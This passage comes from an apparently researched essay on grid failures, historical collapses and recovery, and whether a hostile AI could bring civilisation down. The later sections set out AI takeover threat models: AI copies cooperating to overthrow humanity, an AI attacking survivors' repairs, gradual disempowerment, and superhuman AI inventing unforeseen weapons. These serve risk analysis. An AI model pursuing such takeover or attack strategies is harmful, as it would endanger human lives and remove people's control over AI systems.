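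Most of the failures in Texas and neighbouring states had a common cause, the cold. Freezing equipment accounted for 44 per cent of the generator outages and breakdowns, and fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas, for another 31 per cent. Gas wells froze too, and some lost power when operators cut off customers to save the grid, which left gas-fired power stations with even less fuel. Regulators had recommended winter protection after a similar event in 2011, but many companies had not followed the advice.

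More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC cite at least 210 deaths, while the state later counted 246. Economists estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. Neighbouring grids were hit by the same cold but needed far smaller power cuts, partly because one of them could import nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east, while Texas could import little more than 1,000.

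In some countries, total grid failures are not rare. Nigeria's national grid collapsed twice within a week in January 2026. Nairametrics' *National grid collapses again, plunges Nigeria into nationwide blackout* (2026) reports that generation fell to zero in the second collapse, but that power had already returned to some areas by the time of publication. Nigerians have had so many blackouts that many homes and businesses have generators. A country with a more reliable grid may cope worse with a total failure because fewer people there have generators.

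Outages also seem to be lasting longer in the United States. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic)* cites a survey in which customers' longest outage averaged 8.1 hours in 2022 and 12.8 hours by mid-2025. Worse storms could explain the increase, so it is only weak evidence that the system is becoming more fragile.

### How engineers restart a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to start. A total blackout therefore leaves even undamaged stations unable to run until somebody supplies power from elsewhere. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) explains how engineers solve this problem:

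1. They start a "blackstart" unit, a generator that can run without the grid, often with its own batteries or diesel engine.
2. They send its power along a chosen route, called a cranking path, to start a larger station.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance. After a long outage this is harder than usual, because heaters and refrigerators all switch on at once.
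4. They repeat the process in several places, which creates separate electrical islands, and then match the islands' frequencies and join them together.

If a neighbouring grid is still running, engineers can skip some of this work. After the Iberian blackout they used power from France and Morocco, as ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* notes, along with hydroelectric plants. Power Peak Digest reports that some early blackstart attempts failed, but Portugal's transmission system was fully restored by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00.

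Texas would have had a harder time restarting its grid, because most of its blackstart units run on gas, and gas companies usually need electricity to produce and move it. Some units can also burn oil, but the plants that reported their stocks had enough for only about 72 to 96 hours at full output. ERCOT's simulations showed that it had enough blackstart units, but assumed that gas would keep flowing. According to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, 82 per cent of the state's 28 blackstart units had an outage or reduced output at some point during the 2021 storm. If a first attempt to restart the grid fails, engineers can still repair a unit, bring fuel by road or use another station, but each delay drains the batteries that run telephones and control equipment.

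A restart takes far longer if the blackout has destroyed equipment, and large transformers are among the hardest parts to replace. They raise the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances and lower it again near customers. Few factories can make them, and manufacturers usually build each one to order, with workers winding much of it by hand. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving one may require a special railway wagon. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new power transformer in 2025 at about two and a half years.

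In *What if America Went Completely Dark?*, an introduction to a magazine article by Christopher Cox, Fitzgerald (2026) warns that a blackout could last years if enough of these transformers failed. Nobody has seen this happen to a whole country. Utilities keep some spares, and they can move transformers from less important sites and run a damaged grid at reduced capacity. These measures work when a few transformers fail, but they would not be enough if hundreds did.

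### Why duration matters more than extent

Most essential services have some reserve, so the harm from a blackout does not grow steadily with its length. Suppose a blackout lasts D days and a service has enough stored power, fuel or goods for R days. The time people spend without the service is

max(0, D − R)

A service with a three-day reserve loses no days of operation in a two-day blackout, one day in a four-day blackout, and 27 days in a 30-day blackout. A hospital with three days of fuel can therefore get through a two-day blackout even if it covers a whole continent. This calculation is simplified, because generators sometimes fail to start and lorries may bring more fuel, but it explains why short blackouts usually kill few people.

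*What Happens During a Blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a report for the German parliament, describes the effects of a long blackout. Lifts, electric trains, traffic lights and card payments stop at once. Most mobile phone masts have batteries that last a few hours. Petrol stations often cannot pump the fuel in their tanks. Water that runs downhill from a tank keeps flowing until the tank is empty.

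Over the next few days hospitals start to run short of generator fuel, and patients who need dialysis or oxygen at home are in particular danger. Refrigerated food spoils, sewage pumps stop, and farmers struggle to milk cows or ventilate barns. In Texas the authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water, because burst pipes and power cuts had reduced the pressure in the mains. Some families died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm.

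Petermann and colleagues expected health care in the affected area to collapse almost completely after about a week unless a great deal of help arrived from outside. Over several weeks, shortages of food, medicine and clean water would become the main danger. These projections are for Germany, and a poor farming village with its own well would be affected much less.

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and restoring power to nearly everyone took about 11 months. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 households and found that by the end of 2017 the average household had spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. About a third of the deaths after the storm involved delayed or interrupted medical care.

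The government first reported 64 deaths, but later accepted George Washington University's estimate of 2,975 extra deaths over about five months, or 0.09 per cent of the population. Kishore and colleagues had estimated 4,645, but their survey was compatible with anything from about 800 to 8,500. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the blackout did not cause all of these deaths.

If all of the roughly 56 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power for the full 16 hours, the Iberian blackout would have caused about 37 million person-days without electricity. Puerto Rico, with 3.3 million people, had accumulated about 277 million person-days by the end of 2017. Press reports linked at least eight deaths to the Iberian blackout. Puerto Rico's disaster killed hundreds of times as many people, but it still fell well short of civilisational collapse. The island's schools,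 courts and hospitals gradually recovered, with heavy support from the US mainland.

### When software fails everywhere

A software failure can spread around the world faster than a storm or a voltage surge, because computers in many countries run the same programs. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malware, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread within hours to companies far outside Ukraine and made their computers unusable. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

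Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Its backups of the data that controlled access to its network had all been online, so the attack destroyed almost every copy. One survived in Ghana, only because a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack. While the computers were down, staff took bookings by phone and kept ships moving, and the company lost only about a fifth of its usual volume.

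CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a similar failure by accident on 19 July 2024. It sent out an update with 21 pieces of information where its software expected 20, and the mismatch crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

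CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to fix many of them one at a time, and it took about ten days to bring nearly all of them back. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update hit less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the damage was widespread because large organisations use CrowdStrike to protect important systems. An attacker might do worse by erasing data and disabling the tools that technicians use for repairs. But neither event destroyed many machines, and most organisations could recover once they had clean software.

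### Ukraine's grid under attack

Unlike accidents, attacks can be aimed at chosen targets and repeated after repairs, and both have happened in Ukraine. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches by hand. Since October 2022 Russia has attacked power stations and substations with missiles and drones, doing far more damage than hacking has.

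The International Energy Agency reported in *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024) that Russian forces had occupied, damaged or destroyed about half of Ukraine's generating capacity by 2023. Further Russian attacks in spring 2024 removed about nine gigawatts of capacity. On 23 November 2022, strikes left most of the country without power and forced its nuclear plants to disconnect from the grid. Within days, engineers had restored enough power to run essential services and provide homes with a rationed supply. People have since lived with long scheduled power cuts, and many have suffered or died from cold and loss of medical care, but the state has continued to govern, fight and run hospitals.

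Ukraine is the best available evidence that a determined attacker cannot easily make a society collapse by damaging its grid. Its engineers have years of practice at repairs, and it inherited more generating capacity than it needed. It also connected its grid to the rest of Europe in March 2022, and allies have sent electricity, air defences, generators and transformers. This outside help is much of the reason Ukraine has endured, and an attack that also disabled its allies would remove it.

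Russia has fired thousands of missiles and drones at Ukraine's power grid and still has not kept the whole grid off. An AI that relied on hacking alone might do more damage than the hackers who attacked the grid in 2015, but to keep the power off, it would have to prevent manual repairs or destroy equipment that takes years to replace. These attacks don't show whether an AI could find and use weaknesses that would let it do so.

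| Failure | Cause | Speed | Extent | Deaths or cost | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Trees, failed alarms, poor oversight | Two hours' decline, then minutes | 50 million people | About 90 extra deaths in New York; $4–10bn in the US | Up to 4 days in the US |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | Hours | 3.3 million people | About 2,975 deaths | About 11 months |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Malicious software | Hours | Companies worldwide | Over $10bn | Days to months |
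| Texas, 2021 | Cold, gas shortages | Hours | Over 4.5 million people | At least 210 deaths; $80–130bn | Up to 4 days |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Missiles and drones | Repeated strikes | Whole country | Total deaths from power loss unknown | Days for rationed supply, years for destroyed plants |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | $5.4bn for the largest US companies | About 10 days |
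| Iberia, 2025 | Runaway voltage | 24 seconds | Mainland Spain and Portugal | At least 8 deaths | 12–16 hours |

### Would most Americans die within a year?

A common claim is that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year if the country lost its power grid. People often attribute this claim to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area.

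The figure of about 90 per cent of Americans dying within a year of a pulse attack comes from William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the book, then unpublished, at a congressional hearing in July 2008 and asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether that was realistic. Graham thought it was "in the correct range". He admitted that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, but suggested that about 30 million could survive in a basically rural economy. In its report that year, the commission warned that many people might die but did not give the 90 per cent figure.

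Graham based his number on a comparison with an earlier America, but the comparison does not clearly support it. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and about 76 million in 1900, when very few homes had electricity. In the mid-1930s, when the population was around 127 million, only about one farm in ten had it. The country's population before electrification therefore does not show how many people it could feed.

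The comparison can also be too optimistic. Americans in 1900 had millions of working horses, steam trains, hand tools and the skills to use them. Americans today could not replace these before stored food ran out. Most deaths would then come within the first months, and the population might fall well below the 100 million people that the society could eventually support.

The claim also depends on the whole grid staying off for a year. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (Electric Power Research Institute, 2019) modelled a single high-altitude nuclear explosion and found that it could black out several states but would probably not destroy transformers on a large scale or bring down the national grid. Several explosions could do more damage. The institute is funded largely by electricity companies, and members of the EMP Commission disputed its assumptions. A year-long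 national blackout would plausibly kill millions, but nobody has published a calculation that justifies 90 per cent.

### How much food could farms still grow?

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) estimated one part of the problem more carefully in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They assumed that a catastrophe had destroyed electrical infrastructure worldwide, and with it the industry that supplies farms with machinery, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. They then used a statistical model of how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with these inputs, irrigation and local growing conditions.

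In the first year, farmers ration their stocks of industrial inputs, and average yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, yields fall to 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75 per cent of their yields. Most African countries would lose less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

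These losses would be disastrous, but half of humanity would not necessarily starve, because much of the world's crop production now feeds animals or becomes fuel. Cassidy, West and colleagues (2013), in *Redefining Agricultural Yields*, calculated that using all crops as human food could increase the available calories by up to 70 per cent. If that figure held for the crops in Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario, a 48 per cent loss would leave 0.52 × 1.7, or about 88 per cent, of the calories people get from crops now, and a 35 per cent loss would leave about 110 per cent.

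That calculation assumes that somebody could move the grain to hungry people, which would be extremely difficult without fuel, telephones or working ports. Moersdorf and colleagues modelled what farms could grow, but not storage, processing or transport. Another weakness is that their method compares farms that use many inputs with farms that use few. Farmers who have always managed without machinery know how to do so, but farmers who suddenly lost their tractors might do much worse at first and improve after a few seasons.

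The study's scenario is also far more severe than any failure in the table. Even Ukraine's farmers could still buy diesel and fertiliser from abroad. The study gives a reason to fear a global loss of infrastructure but does not estimate how likely one is.

### Do people turn on one another?

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and they have mostly found that law and order holds. Panic is uncommon, neighbours carry out most of the early rescues, and crime often falls. If law and order broke down within hours, as disaster films often show, a fairly brief infrastructure failure could do lasting damage, because people who were busy fighting could not repair a grid.

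Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006), in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, found that after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, helpful behaviour was far more common than antisocial behaviour, and residents organised their own rescue groups. Officials and reporters had described murders and gang violence in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands of people took shelter. The team that came to collect the bodies expected up to 200 but found six, none of them murdered. The false reports also did harm. The mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop rescuing people and deal with looters, and police shot unarmed civilians on a bridge.

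People do not always cooperate when infrastructure fails. During a blackout in New York in July 1977, looters and arsonists attacked more than 1,600 shops, and police arrested over 3,000 people. The much larger blackout of 2003 caused little disorder in the same city. Poverty, distrust of the police and a recent history of unrest probably contributed more to the 1977 disorder than the darkness did. Even that disorder ended within about a day, and New York's government and economy survived.

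The main limit of this research is that in almost every disaster it covers, places outside the disaster area were unaffected and could send help. It is easier for people to be generous if they expect help within days. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who had spent decades showing that panic is rare, distinguished catastrophes from ordinary disasters in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* (2006). In a catastrophe, most of the community is damaged, local officials cannot do their usual work, and nearby towns cannot help because they have been hit too. He still expected helpful behaviour to outweigh antisocial behaviour, but he thought looting was more likely than in an ordinary disaster.

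Famines are a better guide to what happens when help doesn't come. In *Social Responses During Severe Shortages and Famine* (1980), the anthropologist Robert Dirks described three stages. At first people share more than usual. As hunger continues, they share with fewer people, until each household looks after itself. Finally they become too weak to do much, and even families may break up. This usually takes months, which leaves time to restore supplies, but it also means that good behaviour in the first week of a blackout is little evidence of how people would behave in the third month.

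After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Ricans cleared roads, cooked for their neighbours and shared generators for months. The fuel for those generators and much of the food came by ship.

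## Do societies collapse suddenly, and do they recover?

Puerto Rico could recover because the country that supplied it was still functioning. Some past societies lost their governments, cities and trade with no outsider able or willing to restore them. These collapses were all regional, so none was a global civilisational collapse, but they are the best evidence of how quickly complex societies break down and what happens to the survivors.

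### Three collapses

Around 1200 BCE the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for copper, grain and tin, and some of the tin came from Afghanistan. Within one or two generations many of their cities had been burnt or abandoned. Drought, famine, invasion, revolt and earthquakes all seem to have contributed. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) reports that Greece lost its palaces, the officials who ran them and the office of supreme ruler. Greece also went without writing for about 400 years, having used it mainly for palace accounts.

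The neighbouring kingdoms had very different fates. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, judges that the Hittite and Mycenaean Greek societies collapsed almost completely. Assyria and Babylonia survived, while the Phoenicians and Cypriots changed their way of life and eventually prospered. The wider trading network took about four centuries to revive.

The western Roman Empire took about a century to fall. Gothic refugees crossed the Danube in 376, the Vandals captured Carthage and its tax revenue in 439, and a general deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that ordinary people also lost a great deal. In Britain, coinage, wheel-made pottery and mortared buildings almost disappeared within a few decades, while much of the eastern empire still thrived. Rome was the first city with a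 million inhabitants, and the video channel A Happier World notes that the city did not pass its old peak until the 1930s. That makes the recovery look slower than it was, because other cities, such as Chang'an in China, had grown as large more than a thousand years before then.

The Classic Maya collapse was slower still. Between about 760 and 909, one city after another in the southern lowlands of Central America stopped putting up dated monuments to its kings. Most of the urban population eventually died or left, and forest covered the ruins. Archaeologists disagree about how much drought, war and exhausted soils contributed. Cities further north flourished afterwards, scribes kept writing books until the Spanish conquest, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

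A single city could fall in a day. Attackers burned the Maya centre of Aguateca around 810, and its residents fled so quickly that they left their belongings on the floor. Whole regions took decades or longer to collapse. That offers some reassurance against a collapse within weeks today, but the slow pace may reflect slow transport as much as sturdy institutions, since armies then moved on foot and news travelled by ship.

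### Why complexity can stop paying

Joseph Tainter, whose definition of collapse is the usual starting point, explained the process in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. They tend to adopt the easiest and most useful solutions first, so each addition brings a smaller return. If every new layer of administration uses five units of grain a year, and successive layers bring in 20, 10, 6 and 4 units, the first three are worth having but the fourth makes the society poorer.

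A society in this position has little left over for emergencies, so it can fail in a drought or invasion that it would once have survived. Tainter's main example is Rome. At first, plunder paid for its conquests, but when expansion stopped, the empire had to pay its garrisons out of each year's harvest. Emperors put less silver in the coins and later raised taxes, until some peasants abandoned their land. A simpler society could make economic sense for people who were paying heavily for a government that no longer protected them.

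Tainter also thought that a state can collapse only where no strong neighbour is ready to take it over or support it. Since states now cover nearly all the habitable world, he concluded that the next collapse would have to be global. His argument gives no reason to expect that collapse to be quick. His theory explains how a society becomes vulnerable over generations, but not when it will fail. It is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or the return on it, and an invention or a new source of energy can raise that return again.

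Luke Kemp puts more of the blame on rulers. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls a society a "goliath" if an elite dominates other people and tries to expand its power. As the elite takes more, inequality and corruption grow, rivals fight over the wealth, and ordinary people have less reason to defend the state. A drought or an invasion may then cause it to collapse. Kemp estimates that states have lasted 326 years on average and the largest only 155, according to Kirkus Reviews. He does not regard every collapse as a tragedy, and thinks Somalia was better off without its dictatorship. According to a review in Peace Magazine, he also believes that goliaths are usually bloodiest during their rise.

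Kemp nevertheless expects a future collapse to be global, swift and irreversible, for three reasons. Rulers once fought for their positions with swords, but today's rulers have nuclear weapons. Most people in the past could farm or forage without a state, whereas most people today rely on specialists and worldwide supply systems. Kemp also thinks that threats such as climate change are larger now. The first two reasons make a modern collapse look deadlier and probably faster. They give weaker support to the claim that it would be irreversible, because that depends on what the survivors could do over the following centuries.

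### Do states grow fragile with age?

Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used methods from the study of human mortality to test whether a state's risk of ending changes with age. Across 324 premodern states spanning five millennia, the risk rose over a state's first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. For comparison, a constant risk would be about 0.3 per cent a year if states lasted 326 years on average. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside the society.

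The early rise in risk is good evidence that something wears states down. If some states were simply weaker than others from the start, the weak ones would disappear first and the average risk among the rest would fall. The later levelling off could mean either that old states stop weakening or that only the strongest are left. The study also records when states ended, and a coup or conquest can end a state while farms, markets and towns carry on. Kemp co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for his book.

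Scheffer says in a University of Exeter article that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to the same mechanisms. According to the article, some past societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but they had to reinvent themselves.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

A damaged society collapses only if it fails to repair the damage. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of its buildings, but within days some trains were running and water pumps were working, and within a decade the city had regained its population. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) accounts for repair in her definition of civilisational collapse, which requires nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as food, water, power and government, to be down at the same time for more than six months.

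Rodriguez doubts that the death of half of humanity would cause a collapse of this kind if it left infrastructure intact. She thinks a collapse that killed 90 per cent of people would be very unlikely to lead to extinction within a generation, even with severe damage to infrastructure and the climate. She still considers extinction fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent die and 800,000 remain. She thinks it becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

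Her optimism rests partly on what she calls the grace period. Survivors could live on stored food and salvaged goods for somewhere between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. It also rests on the number of separate groups. If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would do so is

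0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were even a 5 per cent chance of some danger that would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were.

Haydn Belfield reached a similar conclusion in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). He thinks humanity is unlikely to go extinct after a collapse or fail to recover from one, though he does not rule out either. He worries more that the political and ethical systems that dominate the rebuilt world might be much worse than today's.

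Survivors might lack the skills they need. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died because they did not know how to feed themselves in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for millennia. Rodriguez answers that one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, and that tens of millions of them would still have the knowledge and land to survive.

Fuel is a more serious problem for rebuilding industry. Miners have already taken much of the coal that was easiest to reach. A Happier World, which summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's case for recovery, warns that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without that coal. Metals might be easier to obtain than the first time, since cities are full of refined steel and copper. Survivors would also have books, and machines they could take apart.

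Nobody knows how long recovery would take. Florian Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), estimates about 5,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to modern industry, and about 500 from a pre-industrial society. In an unfinished draft, Rodriguez suggested 100 to 33,000 years and put the odds of recovery at 97 per cent or more. The second figure depends on the assumption that people would eventually industrialise again unless a natural disaster killed them first. This is a large assumption, because industry has arisen independently only once. She has since become less optimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for many thousands of years.

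### Recovery while the attacker is still there

Rodriguez deliberately left out a second catastrophe, but a hostile AI could cause one after another. If it searched for survivors, each group's chances of survival would no longer be independent of the others'. It could also attack whatever people had just repaired.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let x be the share of society's normal capacity that still works. Repair needs working people and machines as well as something left to fix, so suppose that it proceeds at the rate r × x × (1 − x), where r measures how good the society is at repair. Let a be the capacity that attacks destroy each year. Then

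yearly change in x = r × x × (1 − x) − a

If the attacks stop, a is zero and society eventually recovers from any loss except a total one. If a is 0.16r, society settles at 80 per cent of normal capacity, but if a shock pushes it below 20 per cent, repairs no longer keep up with the attacks and it declines to zero. Once a exceeds 0.25r, society declines from any starting point, even without an initial shock.

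So a loss that a society would survive after an earthquake or a single attack could destroy it if the attacks continued. But the model assumes that the attacks never weaken. If an AI still depended on people to run its power stations and data centres, it might lose capacity along with society, and the survivors might outlast it.

### Slow damage from AI

Some researchers think AI is more likely to ruin society gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, in which a very powerful system causes one overwhelming event, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption might each be manageable, but together they could weaken trust and the ability to respond until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

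Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the total will be large enough for an existential catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack on a city's water supply would do more harm if fake messages had already taught people to ignore official warnings. Bales assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, and that change is slow enough for people to engage with it. His model therefore applies to a world where the third premise of the rapid-collapse argument, that AI would outrun people's defences, is false or at least much weaker. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside the ways AI might reduce the same harms, so his paper cannot show which effect would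 be larger.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control to AI without an attack or accident. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions can neglect human interests with few consequences. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and governments funded by taxes on machines have less reason to resist. People might lose control permanently without any collapse, while economic output kept rising.

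### Could slow damage lead to a quick collapse?

The slow and quick accounts of collapse are compatible if gradual harm lowers a society's resilience until a modest shock is enough to bring it down. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe research that distinguishes stresses, which build up slowly, from triggers, which set off a crisis. An observer who looked only at the trigger would call the collapse sudden.

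The repair model can illustrate the possible effect if a now stands for all the capacity that storms, breakdowns and cyberattacks destroy in an ordinary year, and stays at 0.16 times the original value of r. Society then settles at 80 per cent of full capacity and the danger line is at 20 per cent, so a shock must remove 60 percentage points to start an unstoppable decline. If distrust and lost skills gradually reduce r by a third, society settles at 60 per cent and the danger line rises to 40 per cent, so a shock of only 20 points is enough.

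In that example people would have had a warning, because ordinary capacity had already fallen by a quarter. The decline would be harder to notice if AI systems kept services running well while people forgot how to run them by hand. Output would look normal until an attack or a fault disabled the AI, and then few people would know how to make repairs.

The historical evidence on gradual harm is mixed. The ageing of premodern states supports the idea that resilience can wear away over generations. But Jehn describes a study of population declines over the past 30,000 years, which found that societies with more frequent downturns tended to recover from them faster. A series of limited AI disasters could therefore leave society better prepared, if people had time to repair the damage and adapt before the next one.

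## Could an AI carry out the missing steps itself?

A human team that wanted to build a new means of devastation would need researchers, equipment, materials and time. A sufficiently capable AI could do an enormous amount of the research itself. The argument's second premise, that such an AI could take the missing technical steps, depends on whether it could also obtain the equipment, materials and time, or do without them.

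### Hundreds of millions of copies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes the case without assuming an AI that is cleverer than people. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system, which is called training, takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If training takes T calculations and one copy needs c calculations a year, the computing power used for training could instead run this many copies for a year:

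N = T / c

If T is 10³⁰ and c is 3 × 10²¹, for example, N is about 330 million. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing, there would still be 330,000, far more than the number of researchers at any laboratory. The copies could also earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

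The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, emphasises speed. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. That ratio is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because an AI performs a vast number of operations for each word it writes. Even so, current systems already write text and code much faster than people do. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and in three days was playing the board game Go better than any human. It learned by playing millions of games against itself. This worked because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can simulate a living cell nearly as well.

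Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity. He thinks rivalry between companies and governments would then offer little protection, since the AIs on every side would be working together. Without that assumption, some of the AIs might expose what others were planning.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further. They expect a superhuman AI to win with technology that people have not foreseen, much as an Aztec warrior watching the first Spanish ships could not have guessed what a gun does. They think people can predict that the AI would win without knowing how, just as they can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner without knowing its moves.

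Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. A weakness of the Aztec comparison is that the Spanish arrived with guns that European workshops had taken generations to develop, whereas an AI would have to invent its equivalent and get somebody to make it. The comparison shows that people can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it doesn't show how much work it would take to invent and make an unknown weapon.

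### How much can thinking speed up research?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a more useful way to frame the disagreement. He asks how much extra progress more intelligence would bring to a task, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with another worker or field. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow may likewise gain little from another brilliant scientist.

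He lists several limits on these returns. Experiments and machines can only run so fast. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Laws and people's habits slow things down, and the laws of physics make some things impossible. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow rapidly. If the errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

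Amodei still thinks the returns in biology are high, and guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery about tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. One of the scientists who warned about mirror life thought that people were 10 to 30 years from being able to create it. A tenfold speed-up would cut that to one to three years. Amodei's guess is about beneficial research, but if a similar speed-up applied to mirror life, society could have little time even with real physical limits on the work.

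Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and an AI thinks k times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

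1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought would make the project only ten times faster. If thinking takes up half the time, the project could be at most twice as fast. These limits assume that the AI runs the same experiments people would, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to run fewer and better ones. It could find the answer in old data, run many quick tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its theories is right. Engineers already plan space probes far more carefully than ordinary software, because they can't easily repair a probe after launch.

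One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget after researchers improved their methods and equipment. It still took 13 years and a lot of physical work. Nielsen gives a stronger example, AlphaFold, an AI system that surpassed human experts on a central problem in protein science by training on public data. That data came from decades of experiments by thousands of scientists. AlphaFold shows that an AI can get much more out of existing data than people can, but its method works only where such data exists, and there may be very little for an organism unlike any in nature.

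An attacker could skip some steps that slow other researchers down, such as getting ethical approval, running years of safety trials and making a product that works reliably for every customer. It might also not need to predict a chaotic system exactly, since someone can cause a panic without knowing who will panic first. But an attacker who must work in secret can't openly order equipment, recruit specialists or test a weapon at full scale.

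### The case of nanotechnology

Scenarios of sudden AI victory often involve molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects molecule by molecule and perhaps copy themselves. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop such technology within a year or two.

Chemists have doubted for decades that such machines are feasible. In a published exchange in 2003, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told the engineer Eric Drexler that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms precisely and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Cells show that molecular machines are possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone could quickly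 design something much more powerful, because they work in water, use a limited range of materials, and took a very long time to evolve.

*'Diamondoid bacteria' nanobots* (2023), by a physicist who writes as titotal, examines one popular scenario. He found that researchers had published computer models of tools for assembling diamond-like structures, but laboratory work had got little further than moving individual atoms. An AI would therefore have to do much of the basic experimental work itself, with instruments that are slow and hard to use.

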